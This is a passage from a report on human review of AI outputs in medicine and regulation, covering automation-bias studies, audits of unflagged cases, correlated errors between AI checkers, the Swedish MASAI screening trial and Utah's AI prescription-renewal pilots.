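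Physicians who received sound advice on all six cases scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice on three of them scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the sound-advice group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. If the whole adjusted gap came from the three cases with flawed advice, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points on average. Looking at the advice was optional, and about 70% of physicians in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

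Flawed AI advice still misled trained physicians in the trial, but without an untrained group, the trial can't show whether training helped. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice made physicians perform worse than they would have alone. The AI was wrong in half of the cases, which is more often than real tools usually are. Errors that frequent could have put the physicians on their guard, in which case rarer errors would be even harder to catch.

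Earlier experiments with medical images found the same weakness. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to about 20% among the inexperienced, 25% among the moderately experienced and 46% among the very experienced. The radiologists never rated images without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how well they would have rated the difficult ones unaided.

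A later mammography study tracked radiologists' eye movements. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to mark a cancer. They also fixated less often and for less time in those cases. Some of them probably never looked closely enough to form their own opinion to weigh against the AI's, and an instruction to "use your own judgement" would do little to change that.

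Experience seems to protect people against wrong suggestions in some tasks more than others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of readings rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers, but stayed at 63% among the very experienced. In the mammography experiment, however, even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion.

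A reviewer who recognises what a case shows may still follow a wrong AI estimate. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which 20 radiology residents assessed written case descriptions rather than images. In 19.4% of the cases they categorised correctly, they then changed the patient's management to match a wrong AI estimate. The more senior residents did this much less.

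Review with AI can work. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women in which AI-supported reading of mammograms raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. Reviewers can also err by ignoring sound advice, not only by following wrong advice. Penda's clinicians often disregarded red alerts that a panel considered sound.

### Losing the skill to disagree

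A reviewer can only correct a tool if she can still do the work herself. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors keep that ability after AI is introduced. At four Polish colonoscopy centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible polyps on the screen, they compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

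The drop of six percentage points fits the idea that the doctors had come to rely on the highlights and searched less carefully without them. But critics noted that the doctors performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 earlier. Busier doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill. The patients may also have differed. Even with AI, the detection rate in the later period was 25.3%, lower than the earlier rate without it, although randomised trials have found that such software raises detection. Something other than lost skill therefore probably contributed to the drop.

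Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs testing, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate these explanations. A better study would randomly assign some doctors to regular practice without AI and later compare how all the doctors perform without it.

Reliance can also build up without any loss of skill. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), an opinion piece that draws on the writer's own experiments, reports that people relied more over time on assistants that gave them answers than on assistants that supported their thinking. When the assistant later went wrong, the heavier users missed even obvious errors. A reviewer may therefore perform worse in her sixth month than in her first week, so any test of a review process should include people who have used the tool for a while.

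The psychotherapy service could have each supervisor rate a few sessions a month without seeing the tool's scores. This would keep her in practice, and comparing her ratings with a second supervisor's ratings of the same sessions would show whether her judgement was drifting.

### 1.2 seconds a claim

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 using software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The software checked whether the test or treatment on each claim was on Cigna's list of those accepted for the diagnosis. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to deny 50 claims.

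Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, and would have taken 25,000 hours at five minutes each. No doctor can open a patient's record in 1.2 seconds, let alone decide whether an unusual history justified a test. The doctors had the authority to pay claims and the training to judge them, but their review was nominal because they had no time and didn't see the evidence.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the process sped up payment for routine tests and that nobody lost care, because the reviews came after treatment. The software followed simple matching rules and wasn't AI in the usual sense. Most of the denials may also have been right, since a 1.2-second review doesn't show that the rules were bad. But if the rules were good enough to apply without a doctor, the signature only made it look as if a doctor had considered the decision.

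The reviewers probably heard about few of the mistakes. When Cigna considered adding one nerve test to the list, it expected about 5% of patients to appeal. If appeals are that rare, a low number of successful appeals is weak evidence that few denials are wrong.

### Judging first

The simplest remedy for automation bias is to hide the tool's output until the reviewer has recorded her own judgement. The EDPS recommends considering this where the work isn't urgent. The reviewer can then compare her judgement with the output, and anyone who audits her work can see when she changed her mind and in which direction.

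Having people answer before they see the AI's feedback does not stop them from changing a right answer to a wrong one. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-ray examinations, then saw the AI's feedback and could revise their answers. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. By these figures, the feedback would raise average accuracy if the AI was right more than about 26% of the time, or 42% for students. But a higher average can hide the errors that matter most. Students' accuracy rose overall but fell by 3.4 points on examinations that showed disease.

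Since everyone in that study judged first, it can't show whether the order helped. Fogliato and colleagues tested the order in *Who Goes First?* (2022), with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to commit to a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Judging first seems to make people more attached to their own answer, which is useful only if that answer is often better than the AI's.

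Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found a clearer benefit in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants chose replacements for ingredients in meals with help from a simulated AI. Those who had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who received the advice with an explanation straight away, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. A service that chooses a review screen based on staff preference may therefore end up with the one that protects patients least.

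A supervisor in the psychotherapy service who has to rate a whole session before seeing the tool's score saves no time by using the tool, so she can rate first only in some cases. She could do so for every possible referral and for a few randomly chosen ordinary flags.

### Reasons for agreeing

Many systems ask reviewers to explain their decision only when they overrule the software. Since disagreeing means writing a paragraph instead of clicking once, a reviewer with forty flags left at the end of the day has a good reason to agree. Asking for a short reason in both cases removes this difference in effort.

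There is little direct evidence on this remedy. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) is the closest study. People using an automated aid in a simulated flight task made fewer automation bias errors when they expected to be held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other aspects of the task did not have the same effect. This suggests that a reviewer's reason should address whether the decision is correct, not whether she followed the procedure.

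Reviewers who are asked for a "reason for agreement" will soon start writing "agree with AI". The psychotherapy service could instead ask supervisors for the time in the recording at which the therapist did or didn't ask about suicide. Supervisors can't supply this without opening the recording, unless the tool has already filled it in.

### Explanations often don't help

Showing reviewers a tool's reasons may not help them spot its mistakes. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper, some with recommendations from a machine learning system. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a simple, easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose the right treatment less often. The explanation may have made the recommendation look well reasoned without giving the clinicians a way to check it.

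In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered once before seeing an LLM's output, again after seeing its answer, and a third time after seeing its longer reasoning. When the LLM's answer was biased, their answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The confidence interval for the effect runs from about 7 to nearly 7,000, so the study gives evidence of the effect's direction but almost none of its size.

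Spatola cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduced over-reliance when checking them was easier than doing the task and people had an incentive to look for mistakes. A flag that reads "no risk assessment found; the patient mentions not wanting to wake up at 31:40" meets the first condition because the supervisor can listen to that minute, but a paragraph on why the session scored 3 for empathy doesn't, because she would have to hear the whole session to know whether the score was fair.

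### Limiting the workload

Capping the number of cases per reviewer prevents the kind of overload that made the lower threshold catch fewer errors in the earlier example, but only if the organisation decides in advance what happens to cases above the cap.

US laboratories that screen cervical smears have worked under a cap on workload for decades. Federal rules let a technician examine no more than 100 slides a day, over at least eight hours, which leaves just under five minutes for each. When machines began to select the parts of a slide for the technician to view, the FDA said that a slide counts as half if the technician looks only at the selected parts, as one if she examines all of it, and as one and a half if she does both. If a full examination after viewing the selected parts had not counted toward the limit, laboratories could have demanded many more slides from technicians who were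 doing both.

A regulator that caps AI-assisted reviews has the same problem of deciding how to count them. Counting every case equally would penalise an inspector who opens the original documents, while counting minutes would reward leaving files open. Any cap gives reviewers time, but it doesn't ensure that a bored reviewer will pay attention.

#### Adding a second person

Some organisations spend the extra time on a second reviewer. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential arrangement, in which the second person confirms or challenges the first person's decision, from a parallel one, in which neither knows what the other decided. The parallel version takes more resources but keeps the first opinion from influencing the second. Either version can fail if each person assumes the other is checking. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their framework to an AI hiring system with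 two designated overseers, and they recommended clearer roles.

### Planting errors

At airport security, software called Threat Image Projection adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag at unpredictable times and immediately tells the screener whether she caught it. This keeps her expecting threats and lets the airport measure how many she misses, which it could not do with real bags because real weapons are so rare.

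Laboratory work supports the first of these uses. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) had volunteers search simulated luggage images in which targets were rare, and most attempts to reduce the number of missed targets failed. A short burst of searching with common targets and feedback on accuracy did help, and performance held up during a later period with few targets and no feedback. The volunteers weren't radiologists or inspectors, but missing rare targets is a problem in those jobs too.

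The psychotherapy service could build planted cases from old recordings that patients have allowed it to use for training. Some should be sound sessions with a false flag. Others should be sessions in which experts agreed that the therapist missed a suicide risk, paired with a reassuring comment from the tool. A supervisor who accepts every flag would do badly on the first kind, but one who rejects every flag would do well, so the service needs both kinds. It must remove the planted cases before anyone contacts a therapist or writes to a patient.

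A supervisor who finds 16 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true detection rate between 56% and 94%, so the service should pool results across supervisors and be slow to judge one person on a single month's results. It should also tell staff that planted cases exist. Secret tests would damage trust when staff discovered them, and knowing that any case might be a test helps keep people alert.

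### Critiques from another model

Software can look for what is wrong with an output instead of explaining why it is right. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). People who saw an LLM's critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The critiques also helped with summaries that other people had deliberately written to mislead. A critique directs the reviewer to a specific passage to check against the original text.

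OpenAI later trained a model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) reports that reviewers preferred its critiques to those of paid human experts in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors. The model also invented problems that didn't exist. People who worked with it invented fewer problems than the model did alone, and caught more real ones than people who worked without it. OpenAI was testing its own models in both papers, and neither involved clinical work.

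*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested a similar approach with 72 physicians trained in AI. They assessed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three LLMs of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

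This is about half of the 14-point loss in the 2025 trial, though the comparison is rough because the two trials used different models. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the traffic light and how much from the accuracy figure. Researchers had also inserted the errors, and other LLMs may spot those more easily than the mistakes LLMs make naturally. When the models share an error, a wrong recommendation gets a green light. The service should therefore test a critic on errors its own tool has made.

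### Google's review after the consultation

In the arrangements so far, a person has mostly reviewed an opinion about a case. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues at Google, 2025), physicians instead reviewed whole consultations that an AI system had conducted without them. The system, g-AMIE, interviewed patient actors by text chat but was not allowed to give them individual medical advice. It wrote a summary, a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician later read these in a purpose-built interface, edited them and decided whether the message could be sent.

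In 60 scenarios, the researchers compared the AI system with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and a group of primary care physicians, all of whom took histories under the same restriction. Raters judged the AI system's history-taking, summaries and proposals to be better than those of both groups. The final decisions after review were also better when the AI had done the interview. Reviewing took physicians less time than a full text consultation, but the consultation time came from an earlier Google study.

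The researchers acknowledge that the set-up doesn't reproduce ordinary practice and probably underestimates clinicians, who rarely interview patients by text and aren't used to holding back their advice. The result also reflects the quality of the drafts more than the quality of the review. If most drafts are good, most final decisions will be good even if the physician approves everything. To measure the review, the researchers would have had to count how many bad drafts physicians corrected and how many good ones they spoiled.

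The physician also depends on the questions the AI asked, and a good summary of an incomplete interview can look complete. Similarly, in Kano, reviewers who read only the notes approved of plans that examining physicians didn't. Google's physicians could at least ask for a follow-up consultation, and nothing reached the patient until they approved it. This gave them more real power than Cigna's doctors used.

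### Telling real review from nominal review

Four measurements can help an organisation find out whether its review is real: the share of outputs that reviewers override, the share of those overrides that are correct, the time reviewers spend on each case, and the share of planted errors they find. Suppose three reviewers each see 1,000 outputs from a tool, 50 of them wrong, and the planted errors are fairly obvious.

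| | Careful reviewer | Guessing reviewer | Hurried reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Correct overrides | 45 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 10 of 10 |
| Average time per case | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 15 seconds |
| Planted errors found | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Wrong results after review | 10 | 94 | 40 |

A careful reviewer and one who guesses can have the same override rate, even though the guesser leaves more errors than the tool made by itself. A low rate is equally hard to interpret. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That would be ideal if the system were right 95% of the time and officers disagreed only when it was wrong, but alarming if the system were right 80% of the time.

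Checking whether overrides were correct exposes the reviewer who guesses, but the hurried reviewer gets a perfect score because she corrects only the most glaring errors. The 40 errors she missed are among the outputs she agreed with. A blinded second reviewer therefore has to examine a sample of agreements as well as overrides.

Time per case is easy to record, and a time as short as 1.2 seconds rules out real review. A longer time doesn't prove that real review took place, since a reviewer who takes four minutes may spend them on the phone and then guess. An average also hides how a reviewer divides her time. A good reviewer may spend 20 seconds on a clear case and half an hour on a difficult one. Logs of whether she opened the recording or the original document are more informative, though she may open a file without reading it.

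Planted errors come closest to measuring whether reviewers catch the tool's real errors, but they cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. The hurried reviewer finds 95% of the planted errors because they are obvious, but misses 80% of the real ones. The service can make planted errors more realistic by basing them on errors that have reached patients or led to complaints, but they still won't include errors that nobody has discovered.

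Turning any of the four measures into a target encourages gaming, as it does with therapy scores. A minimum override rate would push reviewers to overrule good outputs, and a reviewer under pressure to find planted cases might learn to recognise the old recordings by their audio quality.

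## Auditing unreviewed cases and deciding when to reduce human review

Planted errors test what reviewers notice in the cases they open, but most cases in a monitored service never reach a reviewer. In the earlier example of 10,000 encounters a month, the tool at its low threshold flagged 1,160 encounters and left 8,840 unflagged, 20 of which contained a serious error. Reviewers who open only flagged cases can learn that 180 flags were right and 980 were wrong. Those numbers would be the same if the tool had missed 200 errors instead of 20, even though its sensitivity would drop from 90% to 47%.

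To find cases the tool missed, the service needs to draw a random audit sample for full human review, whether or not the tool flagged the cases in it. The new information comes from the unflagged cases. Supervisors shouldn't pick the sample by hand, because they would probably choose cases that looked odd or were quick to read, and these wouldn't represent the rest.

### What a clean audit rules out

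Suppose a share p of the unflagged cases contain an error. The chance that n random cases are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that a clean audit leaves plausible is the one that makes this chance 5%, and for small p it comes to about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three:

95% upper limit on the error rate, after no errors in n random cases ≈ 3 / n

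An audit of 300 unflagged encounters that finds no errors therefore puts the upper limit on the error rate among unflagged encounters at 1%, or about 88 of the 8,840. With 88 misses, the tool's sensitivity would be 67%. Even if the tool had missed 20 errors, an audit of this size would find none of them about half the time, so a clean audit does not prove that the tool misses nothing.

| Unflagged cases audited | Review time at five minutes each | Upper limit if all are sound | Misses this allows | Chance of a clean result with 20 errors present |
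|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 hours | 3% | 265 | 80% |
| 300 | 25 hours | 1% | 88 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 83 hours | 0.3% | 27 | 9% |
| 3,000 | 250 hours | 0.1% | 9 | under 0.1% |

The reviewers in the example have 30 hours a month, and even the audit of 300 cases would use most of that time. A service can instead audit 100 cases a month for ten months and pool the 1,000 results, provided that neither the tool nor the mix of patients changes over that period.

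Larger audits usually find some misses, but the estimates they produce have a wide margin of error. If an audit of 1,000 cases finds two misses, the estimated total among the 8,840 is about 18, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 64.

These figures assume that auditors recognise every error they read. If they recognise 80%, a clean audit of 300 allows 110 misses instead of 88. A clean result from a hurried audit, like one from the FDA's one-day inspections, may only mean that nobody looked hard enough. Auditors also shouldn't know that the tool passed a case, which is easy to hide by mixing the audit cases in with flagged ones.

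#### Sampling some cases more heavily

A service can divide the unflagged cases into groups, or strata, and sample some more heavily. Cases that scored just below the threshold are an obvious choice. Suppose 840 of the 8,840 unflagged cases are in this group and contain 12 of the 20 errors, while the other 8,000 contain 8. An audit that samples 200 cases from the first group and 100 from the second has about a 97% chance of finding at least one error, compared with 50% for 300 cases sampled from all 8,840.

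Concentrating the sample near the threshold gives a much looser upper limit on the total number of misses. Finding no misses in a sample of 100 of the 8,000 low-scoring cases is still consistent with up to 240 misses in that group, whereas finding none in a simple random sample of 300 would have limited the overall total to 88. Sampling near the threshold helps a service find errors to learn from, but estimating how many it misses also requires reading many cases that look fine. The service must also weight each group by its size when it estimates the total, or the cases near the threshold will make the tool look worse than it is.

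Stratified sampling is most useful for small groups of patients. If 400 of the unflagged encounters involved an interpreter, a random sample of 300 would include about 14 of them. Even if the audit found no errors in those 14, the result would be consistent with an error rate of up to 19% in this group. If 100 audit cases were set aside for the group and none contained errors, the upper limit would fall to about 3%.

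### Can a second AI replace the second person?

Auditing takes time, so managers will be tempted to have another model do the reading. The proposal sounds strong on paper. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. But the same garbled transcript or unusual presentation may defeat both. When each checker misses a share m of errors and the correlation between their misses is r:

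share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If each checker misses 10% of serious errors (m) and the correlation between their misses (r) is 0.5, both checkers would miss 5.5% of serious errors. Out of 200 serious errors, the pair would miss 11, compared with 2 if the checkers were independent. The second checker would catch 9 of the first one's 20 misses, while a buyer who multiplied the error rates would expect it to catch 18.

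A less accurate checker can therefore catch more of the errors a tool misses. A person who misses 20% of errors, independently of the tool, would reduce the share that both miss to 2%. The second AI could match that only if the correlation between its misses and the tool's were below about 0.11. People's misses aren't fully independent of a tool's either, since some cases are hard for anyone. A reviewer who has already seen the tool's verdict may also follow it, which makes her misses less independent.

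Several groups have measured how often language models share errors, mostly on exam-style questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, and found that models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more correlated errors. Upgrading both checkers may therefore reduce a service's total errors but increase the share that both miss.

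Adding more models doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so it may be more useful to send disagreements to a person than to count votes. This could still miss the questions that no model got right, because the models may well have agreed on a wrong answer.

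The choice of models matters a great deal, though. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one of them was wrong. For four pairs of models on a set of difficult science questions, the share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. For comparison, two checkers that each miss 10% of errors would score about 5% on this measure if their misses were independent and about 38% if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. This comparison is rough because the measure also depends on how often each model is wrong.

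None of these studies tested models on finding errors in clinical or regulatory records, so a service has to measure for itself how often both tools miss the same errors. It can collect serious errors that people found through complaints and audits, run both tools on them, and count how many of the first tool's misses the second one catches. It shouldn't use errors found through either tool's flags, because these leave out the errors both tools missed. Sensitivity can't be measured from flags for the same reason. A second AI that does well on this test is a worthwhile extra check, but it would not replace the random audit, because only people reading unflagged cases can supply the errors to test it on.

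### One reader instead of two in Swedish breast screening

The Swedish mammography trial mentioned earlier, MASAI, is the best evidence so far that a service can safely reduce human review. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish screening. In the trial, software scored each scan for risk, and radiologists had its output to help them. Two radiologists read each of the highest-scoring scans and one read each of the others, so every scan still had a human reader.

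*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this arrangement with ordinary double reading in 105,934 women, randomly assigned in equal numbers to one or the other. An earlier analysis, which ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises, found that the radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. Single reading of every scan would have cut it by about half, so the great majority of scans had only one reader.

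Higher detection could not show whether this was safe, because a count of the cancers that readers found leaves out the ones they missed. The final analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a screening that didn't detect them, either between two screening rounds or within two years of the last round. Counting them audits every scan that the readers cleared, because a growing tumour usually becomes apparent even if nobody rechecks the image.

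HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading. Sensitivity was about 80% with AI support and 73.8% with double reading. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the AI-supported readers found more cancers without a higher rate of false alarms.

Some news reports described the interval-cancer result as a 12% reduction. The rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI-supported group and 93 in the other, and a difference of 11 could easily be chance. Counts of that size are compatible with anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more. The trial was designed to test whether the AI-supported arrangement was appreciably worse, and it showed that it was not. That is the right question for a service that wants to free up radiologists, and answering it required more than 100,000 women because interval cancers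 are so rare.

The trial supports replacing some second readings, but not removing the first. It tested a system on images from an organised screening programme, where the task hardly varies from one woman to the next.

### AI prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further on paper. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using an AI system to renew prescriptions there, under an agreement that temporarily suspends some professional licensing rules. The system initially covered 192 common drugs for long-term conditions, and it can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed. Patients prove their identity, photograph the label and answer questions about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in their health. The system then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician.

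The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) gives the terms for reducing review. The state has since approved other pilots, including one with Nolla Health, whose app prescribes eight acne creams and gels to adults who may never have used them. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describe the terms of the Nolla pilot.

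| | Doctronic, original terms | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians review every case before the pharmacy receives it | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physicians review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Physicians review a monthly sample | 5–10% of renewals | At least 10% of prescriptions |
| Pass mark for moving on | Named measures, such as agreement with physicians, but no figures | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" |

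A hard stop is a rule that should block the prescription, for example because the patient is pregnant.

Doctronic's original first phase covered only 250 patients across 192 drugs, or little more than one patient per drug, so a system that handled blood pressure tablets perfectly could have advanced with almost no testing on blood thinners. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately after 250 prescriptions within that group, and only with the office's approval. The office also removed two drugs, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. If physicians found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the upper limit on the serious error rate for that group would be 1.2%.

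Nolla's pass mark is numerical, but its requirement for no missed hard stops is weaker than it looks because only patients who should trigger a hard stop can test it. If ten of the first 100 patients were ineligible and the app caught all ten, it could still be missing up to 26% of such patients. The pilot could add invented patients who are pregnant or under 18 to test the requirement more thoroughly.

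Both agreements audit a percentage of cases, so the audit is weaker when there are fewer cases. Ten per cent of 200 prescriptions is 20 cases, and finding no errors in 20 cases is consistent with an error rate of up to 14%. Ten per cent of 10,000 is 1,000 cases, and finding no errors in those is consistent with a rate of up to 0.3%. Requiring a fixed minimum number of audited cases would protect patients better while a scheme is small.

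#### Results so far

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's published results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of these referrals overcautious.

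Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. A second physician looked at the cases in which the first had asked for more information, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved the renewal. That figure is hard to use because rechecking only disagreements can raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The second physician didn't review renewals the first had approved, including any that were approved too quickly.

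The physicians also worked from the information the system had gathered, so, like the reviewers in Kano who read only the notes, they couldn't see what it had failed to ask. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides, presented to the medical board, report that reviewers agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with one another. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the system left out questions it should have asked.

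About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Because a physician was approving every renewal, the absence of incidents reflects the physicians' review more than the system's own safety. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

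#### The objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the agreement only after the system was live, asked the state in April to suspend the programme immediately. It argued that a renewal is a chance to adjust doses and check for side effects, and that patients who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on outdated or less suitable treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objected to any prescription being renewed without a physician reviewing it at the time. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill, and the pilot continued.

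That reply addresses the board's worry about the first phase but not about the later phases, which are the purpose of the pilot. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills, and that the five-member board overseeing the programme included no doctors. The state has since set up a working group with the licensing board, and a physician whom the board chose will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

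In October 2026, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, described Doctronic's Utah pilot as still requiring a doctor's approval for each renewal. The pilot is therefore evidence about how a state can write terms for reducing review, but not yet evidence that the reduction is safe.

### Why the Swedish evidence is stronger

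The Swedish researchers could count missed cancers without relying on the people or the software that had missed them. Utah mainly measures how often human reviewers agree with the software. A patient harmed by a bad renewal may go to a hospital months later where the staff don't know Doctronic was involved, and Utah's agreement with the company requires it to report only the adverse outcomes it learns about. The state could look for hospital admissions among patients with renewed prescriptions, at least for the drugs most likely to lead to admission.

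MASAI also had a comparison group. Without one, nobody can tell whether a 1% error rate among AI renewals is higher or lower than the rate among ordinary renewals. Doctronic's proposal claims that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, a system that asks eight sets of questions every time might catch problems that busy practices miss, and the licensing board's comparison with a careful reassessment would be unfair. Randomly assigning some volunteers to the ordinary route would help show which route misses more problems.

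Both schemes have a way to return to full human review. Half the women in the Swedish trial continued to have double reading, so the staff and routines for it were still in place. Utah's newer pilots that diagnose and treat, such as Nolla's, must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, stop acting autonomously and return to full physician review. This is a good rule, but a company that reviews 10% of its prescriptions will need ten times as many physician hours on the day it applies. The rule will achieve little unless someone has already worked out who would do the extra reviews.

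### Reducing review in stages

A regulator might renew 2,000 licences a month, with staff checking every application, and want software to clear the roughly 1,500 that look straightforward. Before seeing any results, it should decide how many serious mistakes it could accept among the cleared applications. It might accept 0.5%, or seven or eight a month, because it can correct a wrongly renewed licence within weeks. For a decision that nobody could undo, the limit would have to be far lower, and showing that the software met it might require a larger sample than the regulator could ever collect.

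| Stage | What staff check | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Every application, without seeing the software's answer | At most one serious mistake in 950 applications that the software would have cleared |
| Review afterwards | Every application that the software has cleared, within a week | The same result in 950 new applications, and no more mistakes than staff make alone |
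| Sampling | 300 random cleared applications a month, plus all those not cleared | None; sampling continues for as long as the software is in use |

If an audit finds one mistake in 950 cases, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 0.5%. By the rule of three, finding no mistakes in 600 cases gives the same limit, but a good tool with a true error rate of 0.1% would fail that test about 45% of the time, compared with 25% for the test that allows one mistake in 950. Either test is acceptable if the regulator chooses it in advance. If the regulator starts with 600 cases and keeps extending the sample until the result passes, the limit no longer holds.

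In all three stages, staff should review a random tenth of applications without the software. These applications form the comparison group and keep staff in practice at the work they would have to resume if the software failed.

The regulator can set its pause rule using the same arithmetic. If it pauses the scheme whenever a monthly sample of 300 contains two or more serious mistakes, software with a true rate of 0.1% will trigger a false alarm in about 4% of months. If the rate rises to 1%, the rule will trigger a pause in about 80% of months. Slower deterioration is harder to detect. At 0.3%, the rule would pause the scheme in fewer than one month in four, so the regulator should also keep a running total across months, as England's maternity system does. A single mistake that leads to serious harm should trigger a pause regardless of the totals.

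During a pause, the software stops clearing applications and staff check them all. If each takes ten minutes, the extra 1,500 a month take 250 hours, so the regulator might prefer to extend existing licences briefly while it investigates. If the regulator can't correct the cause, or the next sample is no better, the scheme goes back to the first stage. Staff also need to recheck the licences that the software cleared since the last good sample, because any issued by mistake are still in force.

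Each new type of licence added to the scheme should start with a silent trial, even if the software has cleared thousands of other licences. Utah similarly requires each group of medicines to advance separately. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor who wrote about the pilot, warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a system after its adoption without the scrutiny it first received.

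### When the model or the cases change

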